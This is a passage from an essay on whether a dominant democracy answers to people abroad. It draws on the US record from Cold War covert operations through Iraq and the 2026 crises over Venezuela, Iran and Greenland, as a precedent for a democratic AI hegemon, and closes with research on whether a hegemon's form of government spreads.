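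If these scholars are right, the voters of a weak or left-wing democracy had no protection except the judgement of officials in Washington. The same officials decided whether the country was a real democracy and whether to attack it. Because the operation was secret, nobody outside the government could challenge either decision.

Russett also emphasizes that leaders acted secretly because they did not expect the public to accept an open attack on an elected government. This counts in favor of democratic accountability, since fear of the voters may have prevented open wars. That fear may also have limited the harm from covert operations, because an operation small enough to deny was less likely to succeed.

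But secrecy can also allow an action that voters would otherwise have stopped. In the earlier invented example, voters deter the leader only if their chance of learning about the action is above 37.5 per cent. If the leader acts covertly and cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 0.8, below the leader's gain of 3, even though voters care as much as before.

Secrecy also served to make the target less likely to retaliate and to spare the United States from openly breaking its promises to other countries. Even so, O'Rourke found that in more than 70 per cent of cases somebody publicly accused the United States at the time. These accusations were often true, but many came from governments that Americans distrusted, and officials could deny them. People abroad often knew what was happening to them, while American voters, who could have punished the president, had to decide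 whom to believe.

### What Congress changed

The denials became less credible in the 1970s. In September 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spent $8 million against Allende. Congress responded that December with the Hughes-Ryan amendment, which barred the CIA from spending money on covert operations unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees. This made it harder for a president to claim ignorance, and some members of Congress would hear about an operation while they could still object. But Congress did not want to give up covert action. In October the Senate had voted 68 to 17 against banning it.

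In December 1974 Hersh also reported that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. This second scandal led the Senate to create the Church Committee the following month. The committee investigated abuses against Americans, but also published a detailed account of the Chilean operation and a report on plots to kill foreign leaders. It found evidence of at least eight CIA plots against Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965. It also found that the National Security Council had reviewed only 14 per cent of the CIA's covert actions since 1961. O'Rourke adds that no regime-change operation went ahead without some form of presidential approval, so most of the responsibility lay with elected leaders rather than with a rogue agency.

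President Ford prohibited political assassination by executive order in 1976. The committee had wanted a law, but Congress never passed one, so any president can change or withdraw the ban. The order doesn't define assassination. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed the compound of Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in response to a Berlin bombing that had killed American soldiers. President Reagan called the raid self-defence, but O'Rourke counts it as an overt attempt at regime change.

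The dates in O'Rourke's list give a rough measure of what the reforms achieved. No new covert attempt began from 1976 to 1978, but 17 began between 1979 and 1989. Some of these backed movements that many people in the target country supported, such as Solidarity in Poland and the opposition to Pinochet in Chile. Presidents had learned to work with the new rules, and Congress was more willing to approve their proposals after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

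Congress could stop an operation when it wanted to. In December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off covert aid to factions in Angola's civil war, and the Clark amendment made the ban permanent the next year. O'Rourke's list shows the Angolan operation ending in 1976. A new one began in 1985, the year Congress repealed the ban.

### Iran-Contra

Nicaragua was the hardest test of the reforms. From 1981 the CIA armed the Contras against the left-wing Sandinista government. In 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 for the first Boland amendment, which banned spending for the purpose of overthrowing that government. The Reagan administration said it was only trying to stop the Sandinistas from arming rebels in El Salvador, and kept arming the Contras. In early 1984 it emerged that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours. Senators who thought the agency had not properly informed them were furious,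 and that October Congress banned all American intelligence agencies from giving the Contras military aid.

Members of Reagan's National Security Council staff then set up a secret supply network, funded by Saudi Arabia, private donors and profits from secret arms sales to Iran. When congressional oversight committees asked questions, the staff falsely said they were obeying the law, and the committees accepted their answers. The scheme lasted until it was exposed from abroad. In October 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of its supply planes and captured an American crew member, and a month later a Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales.

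American institutions did respond once the facts became public. Reagan's approval rating fell from 67 to 46 per cent within a month in one poll, Congress held televised hearings, and an independent counsel obtained 11 convictions. Appeals courts overturned two, and in 1992 President Bush pardoned six people, some before trial. The charges were mostly about lying to Congress, obstructing investigations and misusing money. Nobody stood trial for deaths in Nicaragua, where the war killed around 30,000 people. Much of the public anger was about the sale of weapons to Iran, which had sponsored the kidnapping of Americans.

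Congress approved $100 million for the Contras in 1986, shortly before the Iran-Contra scandal broke. The scandal made further military aid harder to pass, and Congress refused it in 1988. Some Nicaraguans benefited from that refusal, but it came partly from anger about the scandal rather than concern for them.

### How long correction took and what victims received

Exposure came faster in the later cases.

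| Operation | Early public evidence | Detailed official account | Delay before official account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guatemala, 1954 | Early 1960s, from former officials | 1997, from CIA records | 43 years |
| Chile, autumn 1970 | March 1972, from ITT's papers | November 1975, from the Church Committee | 5 years |
| Secret supplies to the Contras, from late 1984 | October 1986, after the plane crash | November 1987, from Congress | 3 years |

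This is an improvement, since in a dictatorship the official accounts might never have appeared. O'Rourke and Levin both say that American declassification and congressional inquiries made their research possible. But even three years was too long to prevent most of the harm, and no inquiry could return Allende to office or restore the land that Guatemalan peasants had lost.

Victims received very little from the United States. Schneider's sons sued Kissinger in 2001, but an American appeals court ruled in 2005 that judges could not decide the case because it concerned foreign policy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contras and mining the harbours, and owed Nicaragua reparations. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its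 claim in 1991, after voters replaced the Sandinistas with a government the United States supported. President Clinton said in Guatemala in 1999 that American support for forces that committed widespread repression had been wrong, but he offered no compensation. Chile has paid pensions to victims of its dictatorship out of its own budget.

A comparison with the CIA's drug experiments suggests that nationality mattered. Frank Olson, an American scientist, died in 1953 after the agency gave him LSD without his knowledge. When this came out in 1975, President Ford apologized to his family in person, and Congress later voted them $750,000. Nine Canadians whose psychiatrist had received CIA money for experiments on patients sued the agency and settled in 1988 for a total of $750,000. They did get money from a foreign government, but they had good lawyers, an American court willing to hear the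 case and citizenship of a close ally, and few Guatemalan peasants could have had any of these.

### Was Soviet rivalry the real cause?

Many defenders of American policy would say that accountability explains little of this record. The Soviet Union was a brutal and expansionist power that supported its own clients abroad, and any government in the American position would have resisted it by secret means. O'Rourke's archival research gives this view considerable support, since she finds that officials mainly wanted security. In 1954, a secret commission led by General James Doolittle told Eisenhower that normal rules of conduct did not apply to a struggle with such an enemy. A coup could also seem restrained compared with nuclear war or another Korean War.

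But the rivalry explains some cases better than others. O'Rourke classes 18 of the 64 covert operations as hegemonic, meaning that they were intended to keep Latin American and Caribbean countries subordinate to the United States. She traces this policy to the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, long before the Soviet Union existed. Some of the targets were right-wing dictators, such as Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, whom American officials considered likely to provoke a revolution. Former officials have also claimed that they interfered in elections because the other side was doing so, but Levin found that the two powers backed opposing sides in only seven of the elections in his data. He accepts that the rivalry influenced which foreign parties each power considered dangerous.

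The rivalry also cannot explain why the United States kept repeating methods that did not work. By 1956, 13 of the 15 operations it had begun against Communist governments in 1949 and 1950 had failed. All of them relied on dissident groups, and three similar attempts between 1958 and 1961 also failed. In the roundtable on O'Rourke's book, Ryan Grauer asks why a government concerned with its security did not learn from this. Joshua Rovner suggests in his introduction to the reviews that leaders may gamble on operations that are unlikely to succeed if they can deny responsibility for failures.

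Rovner's suggestion is relevant to the argument for a democratic hegemon because secrecy kept these failures from the voters, journalists and opposition politicians who were supposed to notice mistakes. Albanians, Ukrainians and others abroad suffered most from them, and they could not vote an American president out. So the error correction that gives democracies an advantage at home hardly operated, and the same mistake could continue for years.

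Rivalry with the Soviet Union explains why presidents wanted to intervene, while weak accountability helps to explain why so little stopped them. Angola in 1975 allows a rough test of whether the rivalry alone determined what the United States did. The rivalry there was intense, with the Soviet Union arming one side and Cuba sending thousands of troops, yet Congress refused the president's request and ended American covert aid. Congress mainly feared another Vietnam, in which Americans would die. Its members were reacting to C in the earlier condition, the cost to their own citizens, and they showed much less concern for Angolans in the debate.

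## Did the United States show restraint once it had no rival?

If American presidents had intervened abroad mainly because of rivalry with the Soviet Union, they should have intervened less often after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The United States was then a democracy with no rival of comparable strength, a situation political scientists call unipolarity. This period is the closest precedent for how a democratic AI hegemon might behave.

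The American precedent is imperfect because other states could still resist the United States. Monteiro wrote in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that America's armed forces were about ten times as powerful as any other country's, and that its ocean-going navy was superior to all the others combined. But he listed eight other countries with nuclear weapons, including Russia and North Korea, each of which had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if the United States attacked. Others had economic power, as the European Union showed when its courts threatened the flow of data to American companies. Monteiro reserves the word "hegemon" for a state strong enough to control how all other states behave abroad, and he says his theory would not apply to such a state. An AI hegemon would come much closer to having that control than the United States ever has.

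### Would a strong democracy tie its own hands?

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry gave an optimistic answer in *After Victory* (2001), which studies what the winners of great conflicts did with their power in 1815, 1919, 1945 and after the Cold War. A winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them or strike a bargain with them. In the bargain, the winner accepts limits on its power through alliances, trade rules and organizations in which others have a say, and weaker states accept its leadership. The winner gives up some immediate gains but needs less coercion, and the rules may still favour it after it declines.

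Weaker states will agree only if they believe that the winner will respect the limits, and Ikenberry thinks a democracy's commitment is easier to believe. Foreign governments can follow its debates, lobby its officials and legislators, and see policy changes coming. He calls these openings "voice opportunities". They let outsiders be heard in Washington without a vote there, which the objection to a democratic hegemon seemed to rule out.

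People who get a hearing may still have no way to impose a penalty, so a hearing falls short of accountability. The United States also gives a hearing mainly to its allies. *After Victory* explains why relations among the industrial democracies were stable, but Iraqis and Guatemalans had no comparable access. In another article, Ikenberry contrasts two views of American dominance. Its critics can cite many examples from Latin America, while the historian John Gaddis argues that habits of democracy and reciprocity made American relations with Europe and Asia more benign than Soviet rule. Both views could be correct, since they concern different people.

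Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization can bind a leading state. Such a state may be powerful enough to break the rules it writes.

Monteiro expected conflict even if the United States wanted only to preserve the existing order. During the Cold War, a small state that one superpower threatened could turn to the other, but after 1991 a state that the United States threatened had nobody to turn to. Some governments would give in, but others, unsure what the United States intended, would build up their own weapons. The United States would then have a reason to attack before those weapons were ready. It might also try to remake a region, as Monteiro thinks it did in the Middle East after 2001, or withdraw and leave other states to fight among themselves.

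Monteiro calculated that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 per cent. Great powers had spent 16 per cent of their time at war during the Cold War and 18 per cent between 1816 and 1945. The Cold War figure averages the two superpowers, so it may understate the American share. But even if all 14 of their combined years at war had been American, the United States would have been at war for 32 per cent of the Cold War, well below the later 59 per cent.

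But 11 of the 13 years at war came in 2001 or later, so the September 11 attacks could explain much of the increase. Monteiro concedes that the period was too short to test his theory. In *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, Terhalle (2011) replied that unipolarity had been more peaceful than theorists predicted, and that Monteiro had neglected domestic politics in his account of the countries the United States tried to remake.

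### Counting interventions

Most uses of force never become wars, so Kushi and Toft (2023), in *Introducing the Military Intervention Project*, compiled a broader dataset of American military interventions from 1776 to 2019. It includes threats and displays of force, such as sending an aircraft carrier towards a crisis, as well as fighting. Tufts Now (2023) reports a total of 393 interventions, including 114 after 1989, 72 of them since 2000.

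The United States intervened more often after the Cold War. Toft and Kushi's later book puts the average at 2.4 new interventions a year between 1946 and 1989 and 3.7 between 1990 and 2019, according to a blog review by Warwick Powell. The totals from Tufts work out to about 4.2 a year in the 1990s and 3.6 a year after that, so the increase began well before the attacks of September 2001.

But the interventions after 2001 were more violent. Responsible Statecraft's *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history* (2022) reports that interventions limited to threats or displays of force disappeared from the data in recent years, while 30 interventions reached the level of force or war. Kushi and Toft also found that the United States was about as hostile as its rivals until the Cold War ended, then escalated while its rivals de-escalated. The magazine's publisher campaigns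 for military restraint, but these findings come from the dataset.

Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, found a significant increase in US interventions after 1990, even when they accounted for earlier interventions and other likely causes. They think unipolarity may lead the dominant state into more disputes without making the rest of the world less peaceful.

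The size of the increase depends heavily on what researchers count. *A Wiki-based Dataset of Military Operations with Novel Strategic Technologies (MONSTr)* (Gannon and Chávez, 2023) excludes threats, exercises, evacuations and disaster relief, and describes Kushi and Toft's approach as broader. RAND (2019) counted only interventions that met its minimum sizes, and found 145 between 1898 and 2016. The Tufts project's total also changed. The Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Intervention Project (MIP)*, an early description of the project, gave over 500 interventions, more than a third of them after 1999. The National Interest's *Why is America Addicted to Foreign Interventions?* used a list from the Congressional Research Service instead.

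| Count | Period covered | Total | Since about 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tufts project, early version | 1776–2017 | Over 500 | More than 160 |
| Tufts project, published version | 1776–2019 | 393 | 72 |
| Congressional Research Service list | 1800–2017 | 392 | 126 |

On the Congressional Research Service list, the yearly rate of operations after 2000 was about three times that of the previous fifty years. In the published Tufts data, the rate after the Cold War was only about 50% higher than before. Recent operations are also better documented, partly because a 1973 law requires presidents to report many deployments to Congress. But the Tufts data include covert operations only if they have been confirmed, and Kushi thinks the figure for the years since 2001 is too low.

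The evidence is good enough to conclude that American intervention did not fade once the Soviet Union was gone. But these totals do not measure harm, because the NATO bombing that helped end the war in Bosnia counts as much as the invasion of Iraq.

### Iraq before the invasion

President George W. Bush sought approval for the Iraq War from both Congress and the United Nations. In October 2002 the House voted 296 to 133 to authorize force, and the Senate 77 to 23. In November the UN Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to prove it had no banned weapons. The United States, Britain and Spain then proposed a second resolution to clear the way for war, but they could not get the nine votes needed, and France threatened a veto. The sponsors withdrew the resolution without a vote on 17 March 2003, and the invasion began three days later.

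Allies had used the voice that Ikenberry's theory says they have. France and Germany argued publicly against the Iraq War, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade from its territory, which forced the army to give up its planned northern front. This opposition made the war more expensive for the United States but did not stop it. *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry 2019) re-examines his argument in light of later events, including the war.

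Free debate also failed to expose the mistake about Iraq's weapons before the invasion. The administration claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. By March 2003, UN inspectors had found no stockpiles of these weapons and wanted more time. Many American newspapers gave the government's claims more prominence than the doubts, and *The New York Times* later criticised its own coverage. The leaders of the Democratic minority in both houses of Congress were divided, so reporters who followed politicians' lead had less opposition to report.

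### Who paid for the mistake

In the autumn of 2004, American inspectors reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when the war began. Bush won re-election that November with 51 per cent of the vote. His opponent, John Kerry, had voted to authorize the war, so voters had no major candidate who had opposed it from the start.

Voters punished the Republicans more clearly in 2006, when the party lost both houses of Congress. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, resigned the day after the election. Political scientists found that Republican candidates did worse in places that had lost more soldiers, which again shows voters reacting to American deaths. Yet in January 2007 Bush announced he would send more than 20,000 additional troops, and in May he vetoed a bill that set a timetable for withdrawal.

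Violence in Iraq fell sharply over the next two years, partly because of those troops and partly because many Sunni fighters had turned against al-Qaeda. A faster withdrawal might have pleased American voters but left more Iraqis dead. So what voters wanted once they turned against the war would not necessarily have protected Iraqis.

Iraq's elected politicians eventually gained some influence. In 2008 they negotiated an agreement that required all American forces to leave by the end of 2011. The Obama administration later tried to keep some troops there, but Iraqi leaders would not give the troops legal immunity, and the troops left on schedule.

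About 4,500 American service members died in the Iraq War. Iraq Body Count, which tallies reported deaths, recorded more than 110,000 violent deaths of Iraqi civilians by the end of 2011. It attributed about 13 per cent directly to the American-led coalition. Insurgents, militias and criminals killed most of the others. They are responsible for those killings, but the invasion had destroyed the state that might have restrained them.

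Neither the United States nor Britain punished a senior official for the decision to invade Iraq, though several inquiries examined it. In 2005 a presidential commission called the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons, but President Bush had not authorized it to investigate how politicians used the intelligence. A Senate committee examined that in 2008, five years after the invasion. Britain's Chilcot inquiry reported in 2016 that the government had joined the war before exhausting the peaceful options. By then Tony Blair had won another election and been out of office for nine years.

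Iraqis sometimes obtained justice for crimes against them. Courts-martial convicted 11 American soldiers of abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and the longest sentence was ten years. Three former prisoners also sued CACI, a contractor that supplied interrogators. In November 2024, after 16 years of litigation, a jury in Virginia awarded them $42 million, and the company appealed. In this case people abroad could sue an American organization themselves, but it had to be the contractor because the government was largely immune.

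### Secret prisons

After September 2001 the CIA held at least 119 foreigners in secret prisons. In December 2014 the Senate intelligence committee published a summary of its investigation, which found that the agency had used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of these prisoners, including near-drowning and long periods without sleep. One prisoner, Gul Rahman, died in a cold cell in Afghanistan in 2002, probably of hypothermia. At least 26 of the prisoners did not meet the agency's own standards for detention.

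The Senate report concluded that the CIA had given inaccurate information to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department. The officials who were supposed to supervise the programme relied largely on the CIA to tell them what it was doing, as Congress had relied on Reagan's staff during Iran-Contra.

*The Washington Post* revealed the secret prisons in November 2005, before the official account appeared. Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners the following month, and Obama closed the programme in January 2009. In 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to restrict all government interrogators to methods in the army's field manual, and the restriction became law. These laws protect prisoners of any nationality, so an American institution corrected a mistake whose victims were almost all foreign.

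Pressure from voters does not seem to explain the correction. A Pew survey just after the report found that 51 per cent of Americans considered the CIA's methods justified and 29 per cent did not. Senator John McCain, the best-known advocate of both laws, had been tortured as a prisoner in North Vietnam. Military lawyers and officers also argued for limits, partly because they feared how captured Americans would be treated. People abroad benefited because these officials were free to act on their convictions, even though many voters might not have supported them.

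Those responsible for the programme largely escaped punishment. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2012 without charging any CIA officer. In 2018 the Senate confirmed Gina Haspel, who had run a secret prison in Thailand, as the agency's director. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake, sued in the United States, but judges dismissed his case because it risked exposing state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, which had handed him to the CIA, to pay him €60,000.

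### Deaths in air strikes

Reporters also found that official statements greatly understated civilian deaths in the war against Islamic State. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited nearly 150 air strike sites in northern Iraq for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2017. They found that one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample covered only part of the country, but they investigated on the ground, while the military often relied on aerial video.

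In December 2021 Khan published a further investigation, based on more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian casualties. None of the records included a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action, and the United States had made fewer than a dozen condolence payments. The Defense Department released the records only after the newspaper sued. Khan could obtain them because she worked in an open society, but by then the main campaigns she wrote about had been over for years.

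The department responded in 2022 with a plan to reduce civilian harm that included new staff, better investigations and a centre to teach commanders what had gone wrong. In 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it began to dismantle much of this. The interrogation rules have lasted longer so far, probably because Congress put them into law. The measures on air strikes depended mostly on whoever ran the department.

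### Allies by choice

NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024. Poland, Estonia and other formerly Communist countries asked to join, and Finland and Sweden followed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Governments could also tell the Americans to leave. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new lease for the American naval base at Subic Bay by 12 votes to 11, and the navy left by the end of 1992. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, Soviet troops invaded.

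This is the best evidence for Ikenberry's theory. States that had suffered under one great power willingly relied on another for their security, and they would hardly have done so if they had expected the same treatment. But many joined because they feared Russia. If no such threat remained, or no other protector existed, their decision to stay would be weaker evidence of how well the United States behaved.

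### A gift that saved millions

Bush proposed PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, in the same January 2003 speech in which he argued for disarming Iraq, by force if necessary. He asked for $15 billion over five years. He said that only about 50,000 of the more than four million Africans who needed HIV drugs immediately were receiving them.

The estimate of 26 million lives saved depends on a model of what would have happened without the programme. In a narrower study in 2012, Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared adult deaths in nine PEPFAR focus countries with those in 18 other African countries. They estimated that the programme had prevented about 740,000 deaths between 2004 and 2008, which is still several times the number of civilian deaths that Iraq Body Count had recorded by the end of 2011.

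An unaccountable power can therefore do more good than harm, at least measured in lives. Few American voters would have punished Bush for ignoring the epidemic. But the programme was unrelated to the decision to invade Iraq and did not protect Iraqis.

The aid cuts of 2025 tested whether the beneficiaries had any influence over the programme. In *The Lancet* that July, Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated that the cuts to USAID could cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The estimate covers all the agency's work, not just HIV, and assumes that the cuts last and nobody else replaces the funding. Brooke Nichols, a health economist at Boston University, estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had already died by the end of 2025. Her figure also comes from a model, because many affected countries do not record deaths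 reliably and the cuts ended some of the surveys that would have counted them.

American politicians did protect part of the programme. When the administration asked Congress that summer to cancel about $8 billion in foreign aid already approved, Republican senators insisted on removing a $400 million cut to PEPFAR but approved most of the other cuts. The patients kept that money because a few senators valued the programme, while other beneficiaries had too few supporters in the Senate. The aid that survived therefore depended on senators' generosity rather than on accountability to the people who received it.

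### Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. According to *Venezuela and the U.S.* (Breda, 2026), it appeared to be the largest American intervention in Latin America since the 1989 invasion of Panama. Venezuelan officials said about 100 people had died, and the Cuban government said 32 of its citizens were among them. No Americans died. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation.

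Maduro was a dictator who had almost certainly lost the 2024 election and stayed in power by force, so many Venezuelans were glad to see him go. But President Trump worked with Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, who stayed on as acting president, instead of putting the elected opposition in charge. This resembles Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's prediction that an elected leader will prefer a compliant autocrat to a new democracy. Toft warned in Fortune (2026) that force "can topple rulers, but it cannot generate political authority".

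Trump also said openly that the United States would run the country and take its oil to recover the costs. Earlier presidents had usually presented such operations as a defence of democracy or human rights, as The Week's *Why Trump’s foreign policy isn’t new* (2026) observed. Most Americans reject oil as a reason for war, according to the YouGov survey of March 2026, so a president who feared the voters would have had reason to hide this motive. Trump evidently thought he could reveal it without much political harm.

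Congress came close to restraining Trump. On 8 January five Republicans helped the Senate advance, by 52 votes to 47, a resolution to bar further military action in Venezuela without congressional approval. Trump said the five should never be elected again. Six days later, after the administration assured them that no American troops were in Venezuela, two of them changed their votes, and Vice-President Vance broke a tie to block the resolution. The House rejected a similar measure in a 215 to 215 tie.

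A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that about a third of Americans supported the operation, a third opposed it and a third were unsure. But 72 per cent worried that the United States would become too involved in Venezuela. As with Angola in 1975, Americans seem to have worried more about a long and costly commitment than about the deaths of foreigners.

Maduro could not win his release by showing that the raid had broken international law, because the Supreme Court has generally held since 1886 that American courts may try a defendant no matter how the government brought him to court. By the end of 2025 the same administration had also killed more than 100 people in strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs. In January 2026 relatives of two Trinidadian men killed in one of the strikes sued the government in Massachusetts. They faced the same obstacles as the Yemeni families whose suit over a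 drone strike had failed in 2017.

### Iran

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. The Senate rejected a resolution to prevent further attacks by 53 votes to 47. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The Senate again voted 53 to 47 against stopping the attacks, and the House did the same by 219 to 212, almost entirely along party lines.

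Public opposition did not change those votes. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken as the campaign began, 27 per cent of Americans approved of the strikes and 43 per cent disapproved. Defenders of the war argued that Iran had armed militias across the region and might soon have built a nuclear weapon, and that its government had killed thousands of protesters in January. These are serious reasons, but the administration did not ask Congress to vote on them before it attacked.

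On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said more than 160 people died, most of them children. Within two weeks *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found that American forces hit the school, apparently because they used outdated information about the target. The press worked far faster than it had in the war against Islamic State, but by then the Pentagon had weakened the office meant to prevent such mistakes.

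The strongest pressure on Trump came from abroad. Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and American petrol prices rose sharply. On 7 April the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire. In the terms of the earlier condition, Iran had increased R, the harm that outsiders can impose. Higher petrol prices extended that harm to American voters, who had not stopped the war for Iranians' sake but now had their own reason to want it over.

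### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a founding member of NATO. The Week pointed out that taking Greenland by force would break with the modern American practice of generally avoiding permanent territorial expansion. In a survey a year earlier, 85 per cent of Greenlanders said they did not want to join the United States.

Trump refused for weeks to rule out taking Greenland by force. In January 2026 Denmark and several allies sent small contingents of troops to the island, and on 17 January he threatened to impose tariffs on eight European countries until they agreed to its sale. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and American share prices fell by about 2 per cent on 20 January. The next day Trump ruled out force and dropped the tariff threat, citing the outline of an agreement with NATO's secretary general.

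American opinion was also unusually clear. Only 17 per cent of Americans approved of the effort to acquire Greenland, and 4 per cent thought using force was a good idea. Members of both parties flew to Copenhagen to show support for Denmark, and several Republican senators criticized the threats. These pressures came at the same time, so nobody can say which of them changed Trump's mind.

Ikenberry's theory explains Greenland much better than it explains Venezuela or Iran. Greenlanders had a NATO member to speak for them, supporters in Congress, and the weight of the European market behind them. Most European governments responded far more cautiously to the raid on Caracas, though Spain joined several Latin American countries in condemning it.

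A month later the Supreme Court limited the president's ability to make such threats. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six of the nine justices held that the emergency law he had used for many of his tariffs did not authorize tariffs. The ruling helped exporters around the world, but American importers and a group of states had brought the cases, arguing that the power to tax Americans belongs to Congress.

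## Do people abroad fare better under a democratic hegemon than under an authoritarian one?

Supporters of a democratic winner can accept everything in the American record and still argue that American misconduct is a reason to prefer another winner only if that winner would behave better. On this view, if one country is going to have overwhelming power, it will not answer to people abroad, who can only hope for the less harmful candidate.

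The reply assumes that somebody will win. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, calls this a false dichotomy in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that American and Chinese AI are already entangled, since the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model. He also thinks it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. But his argument is about a China that keeps pace, so it doesn't address what the Chinese government would do with a lead that nobody could challenge.

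### Does a hegemon's form of government spread?

Anthropic expects the political systems that build the most advanced AI to shape its rules for everyone else. Political scientists have studied the related question of whether countries tend to adopt the strongest power's form of government. If they do, people abroad would have some power over their own rulers under a democratic hegemon, though they would still have none over the hegemon itself.

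Seva Gunitsky argues in *From Shocks to Waves* (2014) that sudden shifts in strength among the great powers set off waves of regime change elsewhere. A rising power can impose its system by force, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945, or use trade and aid to strengthen local supporters. Other countries may also copy its system because its success makes that system look effective. Gunitsky explains most of the new democracies after the First World War this way, as the United States did little to promote them.

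He tested this by comparing countries' democracy scores over the twentieth century with yearly changes in each leading state's share of great-power strength. He adjusted for income, economic growth, the governments of neighbouring countries and each country's own political history. Democracy scores tended to rise after the American share grew and to fall after the Soviet share grew. In one version of the analysis in *Robustness Checks*, the article's appendix, a change in the Soviet share had about twice the effect of an equal change in the American share. The result for Nazi Germany is less certain, because it comes from only about 500 yearly observations and in another version it could be due to chance.

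The main weakness is that thousands of observations contain very few independent events. Gunitsky's book *Aftershocks* counts four great shocks in the century: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. Anything else that happened at those moments could have caused the waves. For the Soviet collapse, the direction of cause is also uncertain. In reviews of the book by Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues (2019), Kyle Lascurettes points out that, on Gunitsky's own index, Soviet strength exceeded American strength in the mid-1980s and fell mostly between 1990 and 1992. By then, Eastern Europeans had already begun to remove their Communist governments, and losing those governments helped weaken the Soviet Union. Gunitsky accepts that Soviet reforms caused the shock, but replies that it affected other countries in much the same way as earlier shocks had.

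Some countries that become democracies in these waves later revert. Gunitsky thinks this happens because a shock pushes them into democracy before they can sustain it, and he compares the result to a stock market bubble. His later article, *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018), describes thirteen waves and traces some of them to links between countries rather than to a change of hegemon.

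Boix's *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011) covers a longer period, from 1820 to 2000, and offers a theory of when a democratic great power will support democracy abroad. The great power's public likes elections, but its leaders worry that a new democracy in a poor country will prove unreliable or fall to revolutionaries. If a rival power could support those revolutionaries, the leaders back a dictator. Without a rival, a failed democracy does the great power little harm, so they tend to favour elections. This suggests that elected leaders prefer compliant autocrats, as the earlier theory holds, mainly when they have a rival.

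In Boix's theory, an authoritarian hegemon, unlike a democratic one, always prefers dictators abroad, partly because a free country nearby could spread dangerous ideas or help the hegemon's opponents. The conservative monarchies of the Holy Alliance, for example, put down liberal uprisings from Naples in 1821 to Hungary in 1849.

Boix then measured how strongly rising income was associated with democracy under different international orders. Each figure in the table is the change in a country's democracy score, on a 0-to-1 scale, for a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income per person.

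| International order | Years | Effect of income on democracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All great powers democratic | 1918–1932, 1991–2000 | 0.172 |
| Democratic and authoritarian blocs | 1933–1990 | 0.104 |
| Alliances that mix both kinds of state | 1849–1917 | 0.081 |
| Authoritarian hegemony | Before 1849 | −0.027 |

Countries that grew richer were much more likely to become democratic when democracies dominated the world, but no more likely under the Holy Alliance. Soviet occupation lowered a country's democracy score by almost 0.2. American allies suffered fewer democratic breakdowns than other countries overall, but slightly more during the Cold War, as Boix's theory predicts.

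These results are also less conclusive than they look. The international order is the same for every country in a given year, so Boix cannot separate its direct effect from that of everything else that happened that year. He can estimate only whether the link between income and democracy changed from one period to the next, and much else changed in the 1990s, including the collapse of the main rival economic model. His data also cover only 25 years of democratic orders. The first order ended with the rise of Hitler, and the data stop less than a decade into the second.

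### Both sides of the Iron Curtain

Germany provides a cleaner comparison, because the position of the Allied armies in 1945 decided which Germans would live under which power. West Germans elected a parliament in 1949, while East Germans got a one-party state. When East Germans rose against it in 1953, Soviet tanks suppressed the uprising. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when the East German government built the Berlin Wall to stop them.

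The two powers also treated disobedient allies differently. In 1966 President de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command and told American troops to leave the country, which they did within about a year. Two years later Czechoslovakia relaxed censorship without trying to leave the Soviet alliance, and Soviet-led armies invaded. The economic relationships differed too. The economist Paul Marer estimated that in the first decade after the Second World War the Soviet Union extracted roughly as much from Eastern Europe as the United States gave Western Europe under the Marshall Plan.

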